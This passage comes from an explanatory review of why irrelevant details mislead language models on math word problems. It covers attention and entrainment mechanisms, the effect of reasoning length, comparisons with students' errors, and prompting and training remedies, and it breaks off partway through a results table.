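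The same applies to some results on other benchmarks. A model that uses the neighbour's shampoo schedule to work out what Maria spends on soap isn't doing anything the questioner could plausibly have intended. Qwen3-32B's errors on Zheng and colleagues' logic problems are also still errors under the conversational reading, because a reader may expect every rule to have a purpose but still can't validly draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

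The economics exam in *Wrong and More Confident* is a less certain case. The irrelevant passage harmed models that reason by default at least as much as the others, which would be unexpected if haste were the only cause. The models may instead have treated the passage as relevant and then reasoned carefully from that mistake. Whether the mistake was reasonable depends on how closely the passage resembled information a candidate would need.

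Even when an answer is excusable on the conversational reading, a better one is often available. A careful solver could say that Oliver has 190 kiwis, or 185 if the small ones don't count. The published o1-mini answer included a statement that the small ones had to be subtracted, but no reason. Under the usual scoring, which the replicators adopted from the original method, only the last number in each response counts, so a response that gave both totals in that order would have been marked wrong.

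## What happens inside a model when extraneous information misleads it?

If a model answers 14 to the baker's problem with the 8-year-old oven, the answer doesn't show how the model came to use the 8. But when a model's parameters are public, researchers can record its internal values, change some of them and rerun the problem. One such experiment suggests that a model can contain the information it needs to ignore a distractor and still fail to use it. Most of this work involves small models and tasks simpler than word problems.

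### How attention lets a distractor affect every later step

A language model writes one token at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw on all the earlier ones. At each position, the model scores every earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of what those positions contain (Gong, 2026, *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*).

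Suppose a model has written "60 −" and is about to write the next number. If 38 scores 4 and 8, the oven's age, scores 2, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, ignoring the rest of the text. (Each weight is e raised to the number's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each score.) If the score of the 8 rises to 3.5, the weights become 0.62 and 0.38. A weight can be tiny but never exactly zero, so the oven's age always contributes something.

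The model calculates attention weights many times for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and every head calculates its own weights. The distractor can also influence the model through the reasoning trace. Once the model has written a remark about the oven's age, it can draw on that remark as well as the original sentence when generating later tokens.

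There are several explanations of how this process goes wrong or why a model learned to use the distractor, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Attention goes to the distractor instead of the relevant text | Focusing attention more sharply corrects the answer |
| The distractor's content interferes with the relevant content | Weakening the distractor's content corrects the answer |
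| Models tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt | Even a random word becomes more likely in the answer |
| Long reasoning gives distractors more chances to intrude | The same model does worse when it reasons for longer |
| Training problems rarely contain surplus numbers | A model trained on problems that do contain them learns to skip them |
| A familiar problem triggers a remembered solution | Disguising the problem improves the answer |

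### Attention and uncertainty in wrong answers

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, measured attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. Their problems added a distractor to a trivial question. For example, a question about a cat and a dog might include a sentence giving a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. The model gave much more attention to the distractor tokens when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

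This correlation doesn't show that attention caused the errors. A model whose solution already includes the weights has to attend to them to do the calculation, so the attention could be a result of the mistake. Some distractors may also be more confusing than others, which could increase both attention and errors without one causing the other. Lee and colleagues note that a model may also attend to a distractor to dismiss it.

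Researchers can't tell which tokens are harmful from the amount of attention alone. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that mistyped words received a disproportionate share of attention. But suppressing attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy by up to 31 percentage points on GSM8K, apparently because the model needed those tokens to work out what the mistyped words meant. Suppressing attention to a distractor may well do less harm, since a distractor contains nothing the model needs.

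Lee and colleagues also measured uncertainty while adding up to ten misleading passages to each question. They used entropy, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Entropy rose steadily with the number of passages. Because the researchers controlled that number, the passages probably caused the rise. However, the entropy score averaged only the ten most uncertain tokens in each answer. Longer answers have more chances to contain very uncertain tokens, so part of the rise could come from answer length. The experiment also doesn't show that uncertainty leads to errors, since a model can be confidently wrong.

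Attention can also fail by missing necessary information. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, added irrelevant sentences to math problems, such as a remark that somebody enjoys sharing food. Models sometimes overlooked essential statements among them. Overlooking a necessary statement is a different error from subtracting an irrelevant number, such as the oven's age, but both lower accuracy.

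### Changing attention and content separately

Gong tested the first two explanations against each other in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models saw a series of letters and had to decide whether each one matched the letter a fixed number of places earlier. The distractors were "lures", letters that matched at the wrong distance. When the correct distance was two, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures at a distance of one or three, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

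When a model missed a true match, its most important heads had usually attended to the right letter, and had attended elsewhere in only 7% to 16% of cases. When a model mistook a lure for a match, attention had usually gone to the lure, much as in *Lost in the Noise*. Yet with a distance of two, a simple classifier that read the model's internal values could tell that the letter was in the wrong place for a median of 95% of these errors, so those values contained information that the model's answer did not reflect.

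Gong then changed the models in two ways and measured the effect on d′, which shows how well a model separates matches from non-matches and is 0 at chance. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.03 to 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letter each distractor was raised d′ by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen information had no effect.

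This is much better evidence than a correlation, and it favours interference over badly aimed attention as the explanation. But the researcher had to tell the program which letter was relevant, and working out what is relevant is a large part of solving a word problem.

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, studied reasoning models that answer questions about images. When a picture contained distracting objects, the models' reasoning traces included more descriptions of those objects. In one model, accuracy was near zero when over half the described features belonged to distractors, and above 97% when under a fifth did. Blocking the final answer's attention to the distractor words in the trace improved accuracy, while blocking attention to words about the correct object lowered it. So the words in the trace affected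 the answer rather than just recording a decision the model had already made.

### Contextual entrainment

A model can also favour a word because it appeared earlier in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) called this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. When they put a sentence such as "Japan is in Asia" before a question about which continent Greece is on, the probability of "Asia" rose. Even a single random word, such as "Promotion", became more likely as an answer when they put it before the question. Such words often became 10 to 100 times more likely, though usually from a starting probability of 0.1% or less.

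The researchers then searched Llama-3.1-8B for attention heads that contributed to the effect. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 out of 1,024. Without a distracting sentence, the distracting city ranked on average about 1,757th among the possible next tokens. Adding the sentence raised it to about 38th, and switching off the 36 heads with the sentence still there lowered it to about 1,290th. Switching off these heads had little effect on most of the other abilities the researchers tested.

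However, the correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in every condition, so the distractor narrowed the gap without changing the model's top-ranked answer. Entrainment is more likely to cause errors where the model is already less confident. When the distracting sentence was added to questions about the colour inside a fruit, the correct answer was only about 2.6 times as likely as the wrong one, based on the average difference in scores.

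Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested 19 kinds of question and found that many of the same heads were involved across them, whereas Niu and colleagues thought that each kind had its own set. Switching off 80 heads chosen from a mixture of questions worked slightly better on average than switching off 80 chosen for the particular question. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that 2% to 4% of heads controlled the tendency to repeat whole sentences. This tendency weakened in larger models, but the context's effect on the probability of other responses grew, so a larger model may copy less without being less distractible.

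Entrainment doesn't fully explain wrong answers to word problems. The wrong answer 14 doesn't appear in the baker's problem, so a model can't copy it from there. Entrainment could make the model more likely to write "8" after it has reached 22, but something else has to make it keep calculating and choose subtraction.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested what happens when a model keeps reasoning about an easy question. A typical prompt said that you have an apple and an orange, added one to five distractors, and asked how many fruits you have. The answer was always 2. The distractors were mathematical statements, such as probabilities, in 2,500 questions and pieces of code in another 2,500.

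The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one test, they asked for more or less reasoning, with instructions from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a token limit for some models. In the other, they let each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter and longer answers.

Claude Opus 4 had nearly perfect accuracy on problems with mathematical distractors when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with long reasoning in both tests. With code as the distractor, it fell to about 80% when the model was asked to reason for longer. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only in the test that didn't specify how long to reason. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter traces.

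The Claude result is stronger evidence than the DeepSeek result that long reasoning did the harm, because the researchers controlled how much reasoning they requested from Claude. DeepSeek's longest answers may have been long because the model was already confused. But the instruction to "ultrathink" could also have affected Claude's answers by suggesting that the question was harder than it looked.

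In the traces, models consider the simple answer and then return to the distractors, often trying to use all the information in the prompt. The same could happen in less artificial tasks. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning made it rely less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely prevented this.

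Longer reasoning doesn't always make distractors more harmful. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy didn't decline with longer reasoning on GSM-IC, the benchmark of school problems with one irrelevant sentence. In Zheng and colleagues' logic problems, distractors cost two later models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, far fewer points with reasoning switched on than off. However, *Lost in the Noise* reports that accuracy declined as reasoning traces grew longer in noisy contexts, and that distractors resembling the question made models write more and score lower. Text distractors also lengthened reasoning and lowered accuracy in the models that Bae and colleagues tested, whereas distracting objects in an image lowered accuracy without lengthening the reasoning.

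Even without an added distractor, a model can reach a correct answer and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), Caldarella, Talon and colleagues interrupted reasoning traces at successive points and made the model answer. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised average accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points. Choosing that stopping point requires knowing the right answer, and some of those early answers could be lucky guesses. But models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier, so luck probably isn't the main reason.

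### Training on problems without surplus numbers

The training-data account explains why a model might try to use all the information in a problem. If 98 of every 100 training problems require all their numbers, a model that always uses every number can solve those 98, and learning to judge relevance can add at most two more. Training that rewards correct answers therefore does little to teach this skill.

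Using every number in a problem is an example of what researchers call shortcut learning. *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?* (2022) gives the example of a program that labels an image as a sheep when it contains only grass. Relying on the grass works as long as there is a sheep on it, just as using every number works until a problem includes an irrelevant one, such as the age of an oven.

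If this account is right, training on different problems should produce different behaviour. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on computer-generated school problems. Many of the problems included unnecessary quantities, but the sample solutions calculated only the necessary ones. The model reached 99% accuracy on new problems of the same kind and almost always skipped unnecessary calculations.

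Before the model wrote its first step, its internal values also showed which quantities it would need. They contained information about how irrelevant quantities depended on one another, too. The model had learned to leave those quantities out of its solution, but it still processed the relationships between them.

This experiment shows that a model can learn to skip surplus quantities by training on suitable problems, but not that a lack of such problems caused any commercial model's errors. The closest evidence for that is the small Llama model trained only on clean problems, whose performance dropped sharply on GSM-DC.

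### Reciting the solution to a familiar problem

A model may also repeat the solution it learned for a similar problem, even though the conditions have changed. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with RoR-Bench, a set of elementary reasoning problems with small changes. They report that changing one phrase could reduce the performance of top models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 by 60%.

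Malek and colleagues made 97 famous puzzles trivial with similarly small edits. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they clearly can, because pairing each purple one with a yellow one turns them all maroon. Models that did well on the original puzzles often failed on the easy versions and reused steps from the harder solutions.

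The researchers then kept the easy logic of 64 puzzles but changed the story, for instance by replacing chameleons with football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on these disguised versions, so an inability to solve the easy problem can't fully explain the failures. But the models may have taken the edited puzzle for a misquotation of the famous one and answered the question they thought the user meant. Telling the models that the numbers were correct as written would test this.

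Gema and colleagues found that distractors can help when a trivial question resembles a well-known paradox. One of their questions gives the chance of a shared birthday among people "in a room" and then asks how many rooms there are. When they asked models for a set amount of reasoning, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. They attribute this to the extra text making the paradox harder to recognize, so that the model was more likely to answer the actual question.

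### What is still missing for word problems

In Qu and Gomes's experiment, plausible distractors did much more harm than neutral statements with the same number. Neither entrainment nor a simple habit of using every number can explain this difference, but Mirzadeh and colleagues' idea that models copy steps from similarly worded training problems could. Researchers could test that idea on a model whose training text is public. They would count how often each kind of remark, such as one about damaged or discounted items, leads to a calculation in that text, and then check whether the kinds that most reliably do so are also the most harmful distractors.

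Gong's method would test a different part of the process. Researchers could give a reasoning model the baker's problem and weaken the content of the oven sentence either only while the model plans its solution or only while it calculates. If the answer changed from 14 to 22 only when they weakened it during planning, the error would be in choosing what to calculate, and sharper attention during the arithmetic would come too late to prevent it.

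## Do students and models go wrong in the same way?

Language models have made some, but not all, of the errors that children make on word problems. A child and a model may also give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Two studies from 2024 compare students and models most directly. The models they tested are now old, so the scores are out of date, but the study designs are still useful.

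### Testing models for children's difficulties

Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, tested 12 models for three effects that earlier researchers had found in children. For each effect, the team generated 500 pairs of new problems that differed only in the feature under test. Most models answered both with and without writing out their steps, for a total of 23 tests per effect. The table gives simplified examples. In all but the last row, Alice starts with 5 apples.

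| Stage | Easier for children | Harder for children | Tests with a significant effect like children's | GPT-4 Turbo, easier and harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the text | Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice. | Alice has 3 more apples than Bob. | 20 of 23 | 90.4%, 72.4% |
| Planning the solution | Alice gave Bob 3 apples. How many does she have? | Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice. How many does he have? | 21 of 23 | 99.2%, 91.4% |
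| Calculating | 25 − 3 | 22 − 3, which requires borrowing | At most 1 of 23 | 99.6%, 99.6% |

None of these problems contained a distractor. The first row is still relevant because inconsistent wording and extra numbers both mislead a solver who relies on numbers and keywords.

The last row shows the clearest difference between children and models. Psychologists attribute children's trouble with carrying and borrowing partly to working memory, and Opedal and colleagues suggest that models may not have the same limit. The difference is less clear for the smallest models. Four versions of Llama 2 scored 5 to 7 points lower on the harder sums when they answered without steps, although at most one of the 23 results remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

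Opedal and colleagues think the models most likely picked up the other two effects from text written by people. They couldn't inspect the training data, so they looked at three public collections of word problems. They found 15 comparisons with consistent wording and 3 with inconsistent wording, and estimated that 260 problems involved giving or receiving something and 18 involved a comparison. These counts fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the collections are a tiny part of a model's training data.

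The study also can't show whether the effects are as large in models as in children. The researchers could obtain the original problems from only one earlier study, which tested undergraduates on eight pairs of problems.

### The same problems for pupils and GPT-4

Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024), in *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, did include distractors. They wrote five versions of each of 25 problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements and choices. In one problem, 3 girls find 9 white pearls, and the solver must count the ways to divide them. The version with a distractor adds that the girls are professional divers who can hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes. Another version turns the problem into a longer story about pirates and gold bars. Some of the story versions also contain irrelevant numbers.

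The participants were 35 Ukrainian pupils and undergraduates aged 13 to 18, all with experience of mathematics competitions. The researchers divided them into five groups of seven and gave each group a different mixture of versions, so nobody saw the same problem twice. For the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, they counted only the best five people in each group.

| Version | Students | GPT-4 Turbo | Mixtral |
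|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 82% | 42% |
| With irrelevant information, such as numbers | 64% | 77% | 26% |
| Retold as a longer story | 74% | 70% | 23% |
| Different, usually larger numbers | 70% | 67% | 23% |
| Formal mathematical language | 63% | 94% | 38% |

The added information lowered the students' score by 14 points, GPT-4's by 5 and Mixtral's by 16. Nikolaiev and colleagues concluded that the changes did not affect the students, because none of the differences between versions was statistically significant in the students' results. That conclusion is too strong for such a small study. Each of the students' percentages is based on 125 answers, so the 14-point drop has a margin of error of roughly 11 points if the answers were independent. The added information may well have hurt these students more than GPT-4.

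The longer stories had the opposite pattern, lowering GPT-4's score by 12 points and the students' by 4. They also changed the style, names and length of the problems, so the drops can't be attributed to the extraneous information alone. In one problem, though, the cause of GPT-4's error is clear. A knight can travel between towns in 3 × 5 = 15 ways, and the story includes a choice of 7 horses. GPT-4 multiplied by 7 and answered 105. It failed this problem in all five runs, while all five students solved it. Riding a different horse could arguably count as a different way to travel, but the students evidently didn't read it that way.

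### Do models make sense of word problems?

In their 2025 review, Strohmaier and colleagues argue that language models always do what students do when they use direct translation, which is to go straight from numbers and keywords to a calculation. They argue that a language model never builds a problem model because it only produces text from learned probabilities. The shortcut works on standard problems but fails when the situation described in the problem matters.

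The review supports this argument. It covers 213 studies of models, 146 of which used GSM8K, and finds that the most popular collections consist mainly of standard problems. Developers have therefore mostly tested and improved models on problems that can be solved without thinking about the situation they describe.

Second, Strohmaier and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 287 problems, five times each, and marked the answers by hand. The reasoning model o3 solved all 213 standard problems every time, including 20 from the international PISA school survey that 15-year-olds solve 41% of the time on average. On 39 classic problems that depend on real-world knowledge or make no sense, the share of acceptable answers rose only from 51% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% for GPT-5. When a problem made no sense, o3 still calculated an answer without comment 29% of the time. *Large Language Models Struggle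 with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, by Ma, Dai and colleagues, likewise found that models often treat unreasonable problems as if they were well posed.

Models produce text by predicting the next token, but that doesn't tell us what they have to represent in order to predict well. Before a small model wrote the first step of its solution, Ye and colleagues could tell from its internal values which quantities it would need. This representation is closer to a problem model than to a list of numbers and keywords, although it doesn't amount to picturing the situation in the problem.

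The wrong answers are also ambiguous. Some children who calculated the captain's age knew that the calculation made no sense but thought that school required an answer. For their review, Strohmaier and colleagues told every model in the prompt that it was solving a mathematical word problem, which may have created a similar expectation. They think different prompts or training would very likely improve the results.

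The best evidence against the review's conclusion comes from *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), the replication that audited its distractors. The three models it tested lost almost no points on the clearly irrelevant statements. A solver that merely turned keywords into operations should have lost points even on those.

The replication doesn't explain why o3 answers nonsensical questions. But the review's results are evidence that models, like many pupils, are too willing to answer, and only weak evidence that models have no representation of the situation a problem describes.

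### Comparing newer models with people

A stricter comparison would give the same distractor problems to people and to current models and check whether they make the same mistakes. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* leaves such a study to future work, but predicts that people will make more errors and take longer as the number of distractors grows, and that distractors on the same subject as the question will do more harm.

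SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations, gives a rough comparison of overall scores. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and the best model in mid-2026, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%. The nine people answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, so the 2-point difference means very little. Even equal scores would not show that people and models miss the same questions.

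*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that most of the models' wrong answers to classic reasoning puzzles differed from the wrong answer people usually give. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error more often than any other model, but only in 21.7% of cases.

In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the latest commercial models no longer showed the biases that earlier studies had reported on classic tests, but they may have recognized the puzzles from their training data. A comparison of distractor errors would therefore need problems that neither the students nor the models have seen.

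### What the separate studies suggest

Until then, most of the comparison has to rely on separate studies of students and models. "Untested" in the table means the studies don't measure anything similar enough to compare.

| Feature | Students | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical or literal distractors | Numbers lowered scores in Ng's studies, but words did not | Neutral statements did more harm with a number than without digits | Alike |
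| One or several | One irrelevant number did as much harm as three | More distractors usually lower scores further | Different |
| Position | Position affected the scores of children at risk of difficulties | GSM-IC always puts the distractor just before the question | Untested |
| Skill or model size | Poor and average pupils lost about equally | Drops in logic ranged from about 1 point for the best model to 26 for a weaker one | Different |
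| Time or tokens | Irrelevant pictures slowed 9-year-olds down | Distractors nearly doubled the traces of small reasoning models | Alike |
| Warnings | Telling students which details were irrelevant removed the harm in lessons | ChatGPT solved the kiwi problem in one trial after a strong hint | Untested |

The similarity in the first row is only a general tendency. Children with attention difficulties had more trouble with irrelevant words than with irrelevant numbers. Models were affected more by what a statement seemed to imply than by whether it contained a number.

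The difference in the second row may come partly from the amount of irrelevant information tested. Ng added at most three pieces, while researchers have given models dozens of extra statements or even whole extra problems. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, five small models solved 89.3% of the math problems when each appeared alone, 86.8% when each was placed among 19 irrelevant problems and 75.3% among 49. Children might also do worse among 49 irrelevant problems.

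In the same experiment, 49 irrelevant problems lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 16.5 points but the larger Qwen3-14B's by only 1.5. Ng compared only poor and average pupils, a much narrower range of ability. Expert adults might resist distractors as well as the best models do.

Very weak solvers also complicate the comparison, because they have few correct answers to lose. This was true of Hickendorff's third graders on two-step problems. Al Nazi and colleagues make the same point about Llama 3 8B, which lost just 3.2 points on one set of Bangla problems, probably because it solved only 26.4% of the clean versions.

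*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) describes a well-known tendency of models to overlook information in the middle of a long text. That finding is about the position of information the model needs, so it doesn't show whether a distractor in a five-line problem does more harm at the beginning or the end.

### One wrong answer, three possible causes

In rows marked "alike," students and models make similar errors, but possibly for different reasons. Suppose the baker's problem includes the sentence "Six of the rolls are smaller than the others." The answer is still 22, because the smaller rolls count too, but a solver might subtract the 6 and answer 16. Here are three ways to make that mistake.

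| Cause | How the solver gets 16 | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Limited memory | Remembers 60, 38 and 6, but forgets what the 6 described and treats it as rolls that are gone | Writing down what each number means |
| Habit | Has nearly always needed every number, so finds a use for the 6 | Practice on problems with and without surplus numbers |
| Conversational inference | Assumes that nobody would mention the small rolls unless they didn't count | Asking how many rolls are left "including the small ones" |

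A model is unlikely to forget the 6 as a child might, because the whole problem remains in its input. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* also describes a test in which models had to remember the words "tiger", "red" and "July" while solving a math problem. Their accuracy was 88.3% without this task and 88.5% with it. Counting how often the word "the" appeared lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, and an extra multiplication lowered it by 3.2 points. The three words stayed in the prompt, so remembering them doesn't burden a model as it would a child who has only heard them.

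A model can still mix up information that it hasn't lost, as in Gong's letter task. This interference could produce the same error as a child's overloaded memory, even when the model has room for all the information.

Weak inhibition might be a closer parallel. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Suketu Patel and colleagues gave models the Stroop task, which requires naming the ink color of a printed color word instead of reading the word. Models and people both have more practice reading words than naming ink colors. People can keep suppressing the reading habit throughout a long list, but the models' performance collapsed, Neuroscience News reports. However, the task also requires models to interpret an image, so it doesn't show that weak inhibition makes models subtract irrelevant numbers.

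Habit is the easiest explanation to imagine for why both pupils and models use irrelevant numbers, since they learn from similar problems, in which nearly every number is needed. But they learn in different ways, and a pupil, who also learns what pleases a teacher, may use a number while suspecting that it isn't needed.

Models could also make the same conversational inference that people make, or at least copy its results from human text. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) reports that people and weaker models both had particular trouble with questions that invited a possibly appropriate inference. The questions tested language comprehension, not arithmetic.

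Models can learn the effects of a human limitation from text without having the limitation themselves. Opedal and colleagues suggest looking for biases that children have and adults lack. Adults write most of the text that models learn from, so a model with such a bias is less likely to have copied it. To apply this to distractors, researchers would first have to give children and adults the same problems with and without distractors, and find the distractors that mislead only the children.

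## Which prompts and training methods make models more robust?

Models lose much less accuracy to distractors after training on problems with distractors, or when they have to mark the relevant quantities before calculating. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information helps less. The training experiments used models with at most about 30 billion parameters, which had more lost accuracy to regain than the best models of 2026.

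### Early remedies

In 2023, Shi and colleagues tried adding the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt for code-davinci-002, using a worked example that contained a distractor, and taking the most common of 20 answers. These are the model's scores on problems with one distractor.

| Remedy | Writing out steps | Answering sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
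| None | 72.4% | 77.5% |
| Instruction to ignore | 77.8% | 80.6% |
| Worked example with a distractor | 76.8% | 80.7% |
| Instruction and example | 78.1% | 82.8% |
| Majority vote over 20 answers | 88.1% | 93.4% |

The vote helped most, and it made the model more robust as well as more accurate. With steps, the accuracy drop shrank from 22.6 to 7.9 points, while the clean score rose only from 95% to 96%. With sub-questions, the drop shrank from 16.5 to 5.6 points, while the clean score rose from 94% to 99%. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another, but not when most attempts contain the same mistake. It also requires 20 answers to every problem.

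Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had Llama-2-70B-chat extract the relevant text from each problem, then solve the problem from that text alone. With on-topic distractors, this raised its accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. Simply telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve its accuracy.

In a separate test, the model answered factual questions with a user's opinion added. Rewriting the prompt raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, but only to 74.5% when the prompt also included the original text. Removing the original therefore helps, but any necessary sentence that the model leaves out of the rewrite is lost.

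In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues tested three more recent prompting methods that refine the prompt or reorganize the information in it. None noticeably improved robustness. The methods often removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information the model needed.

Worked examples that contain distractors can also lower a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered correct examples without changing the question that followed. On hard logic problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.8% with eight ordinary examples but 51.9% when all eight contained distracting facts, slightly below its 53.0% with no examples. The larger Qwen3.5-27B barely changed, from 87.1% to 86.6%. The researchers also shuffled the statements in the altered examples, so the distractors may not account for the whole loss.

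### Training on problems with distractors

Anantheswaran and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, meaning they trained them further on sample problems and solutions. Their dataset, PROBLEMATHIC, contains problems with and without irrelevant numbers. In one problem, a shop has 600 bags of dog food and 327 bags of cat food, and the text also gives weights. The sample solution first explains that the weights don't matter, then lists the two relevant numbers and subtracts.

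The table shows the average scores of the three models, calculated from the published results.

| Problems | Training | Clean | With distractors | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Without distractors | 57.1% | 47.0% | 10.1 |
| One operation | With distractors | 56.7% | 54.1% | 2.6 |
| Several operations | Without distractors | 25.9% | 21.4% | 4.5 |
| Several operations | With distractors | 27.7% | 28.5% | −0.8 |

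On average, training with distractors removed most of the drop in scores and left scores on clean problems about the same. But the results varied, and the largest model, Llama-2 13B, gained nothing on one-operation problems with distractors. The published percentages correspond to about 80 clean one-operation problems and 61 with distractors, so the test sets were small and not matched one to one.

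Training on both kinds of problem together gave almost no benefit. Accuracy averaged 48.8% on one-operation problems with distractors. This is surprising because the combined set included the distractor problems. The result may reflect the small tests or the way the researchers combined the data. But in the GSM-DC experiments, a model trained on both kinds scored 70.0% with distractors, close to the 73.2% scored by a model trained only on distractor problems.

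### How strong should the training distractors be?

The GSM-DC paper, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, also varied the number of distractors in the training problems. It trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 computer-generated problems with up to 15 steps. A two-step problem had at most two distractors at the light level, three or four at the medium level, and at least five at the hard level.

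They then tested each version on new problems of the same length and on longer ones with 16 to 22 steps. The table gives the share of flawless solutions.

| Training distractors | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, distractors | Drop (points) | 16–22 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 46.0 | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Light | 67.3% | 64.8% | 2.5 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
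| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% | 3.6 | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Hard | 82.3% | 78.0% | 4.3 | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| All three levels | 78.1% | 73.2% | 4.9 | 15.6% | 15.3% |

Training with hard distractors gave the highest scores on every test. Training with light distractors gave the smallest drop in score when distractors were added to problems, but only because that model did much worse on clean problems. Choosing a training method by the drop alone would therefore lead a developer to the wrong one.

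The 15-point drop in the clean score after light training is hard to explain, because problems with so few distractors are nearly clean. The light problems may have differed in some other way, or results may vary a lot from one training run to the next. Training with hard distractors beat training with none by a convincing margin on problems of up to 15 steps, but the ranking of the levels needs confirmation with repeated runs and larger models.

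The longer problems differed from the training problems only in length. They contained the same kinds of distractor, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could ignore an unfamiliar kind.

The researchers then added a search in which the model generates several next steps, a second model scores each partial solution, and the search continues from the best ones. They trained the scoring model on correct solutions and on versions into which they had inserted irrelevant quantities or arithmetic errors.

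With this search, the model trained on hard distractors improved from 18.6% to 24.2% on the longer problems with distractors, but only from 78.0% to 79.5% on the shorter ones. The model trained on clean problems barely improved on the shorter ones, from 35.9% to 36.4%. A search can only choose among the steps a model generates, and the model trained on clean problems may rarely have generated the right ones.

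### How answer-only rewards can reinforce a distracted trace

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models often rewards only the final answer. In one common method, GRPO, the model writes several traces for the same problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Here are four possible traces for the baker's problem with the 8-year-old oven.

| Trace | Reasoning | Answer | Reward |
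|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ignores the age and calculates correctly | 22 | 1 |
| B | Subtracts the age to get 14, then adds 8 back because 14 seems low | 22 | 1 |
| C | Subtracts the age | 14 | 0 |
| D | Ignores the age but calculates 60 − 38 as 12 | 12 | 0 |

Training then proceeds as follows.

1. The grader compares each answer with 22 and ignores the reasoning.
2. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B are above average and C and D are below.
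3. Training makes all the steps in A and B more likely, including B's subtraction of the oven's age.
4. It makes all the steps in C and D less likely, including D's correct decision to ignore the age.

In this group, the effects on how often the model uses the oven's age roughly cancel out. Over many problems, answer-only rewards will still discourage using distractors if doing so leads to more wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's traces use the distractor, and 30% of those reach the right answer, compared with 80% of the others. The average reward across all traces is 0.55. Traces that use the distractor average 0.25 less than that, so they become less common.

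But if both kinds of trace lead to the right answer equally often, training favours neither. This can happen when the model remembers the answer or can easily guess it. Lee and colleagues report that models trained this way often earned rewards even when they failed to filter out the noise.

### Rewarding the right source

Lee and colleagues therefore added a second reward for finding the useful information. The model must copy or paraphrase that information in a marked part of its reasoning, and a judge model compares the passage with the correct source. In the baker's problem, trace D could now earn the second reward for selecting the right numbers despite its arithmetic error, while trace B could lose it if its passage included the oven's age.

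Questions in the training data came with a helpful hint, a distractor, both or neither. Lee and colleagues then tested three models on 11 sets of tasks, ranging from mathematics to using software tools. The table gives average scores when the distractors resembled the question.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
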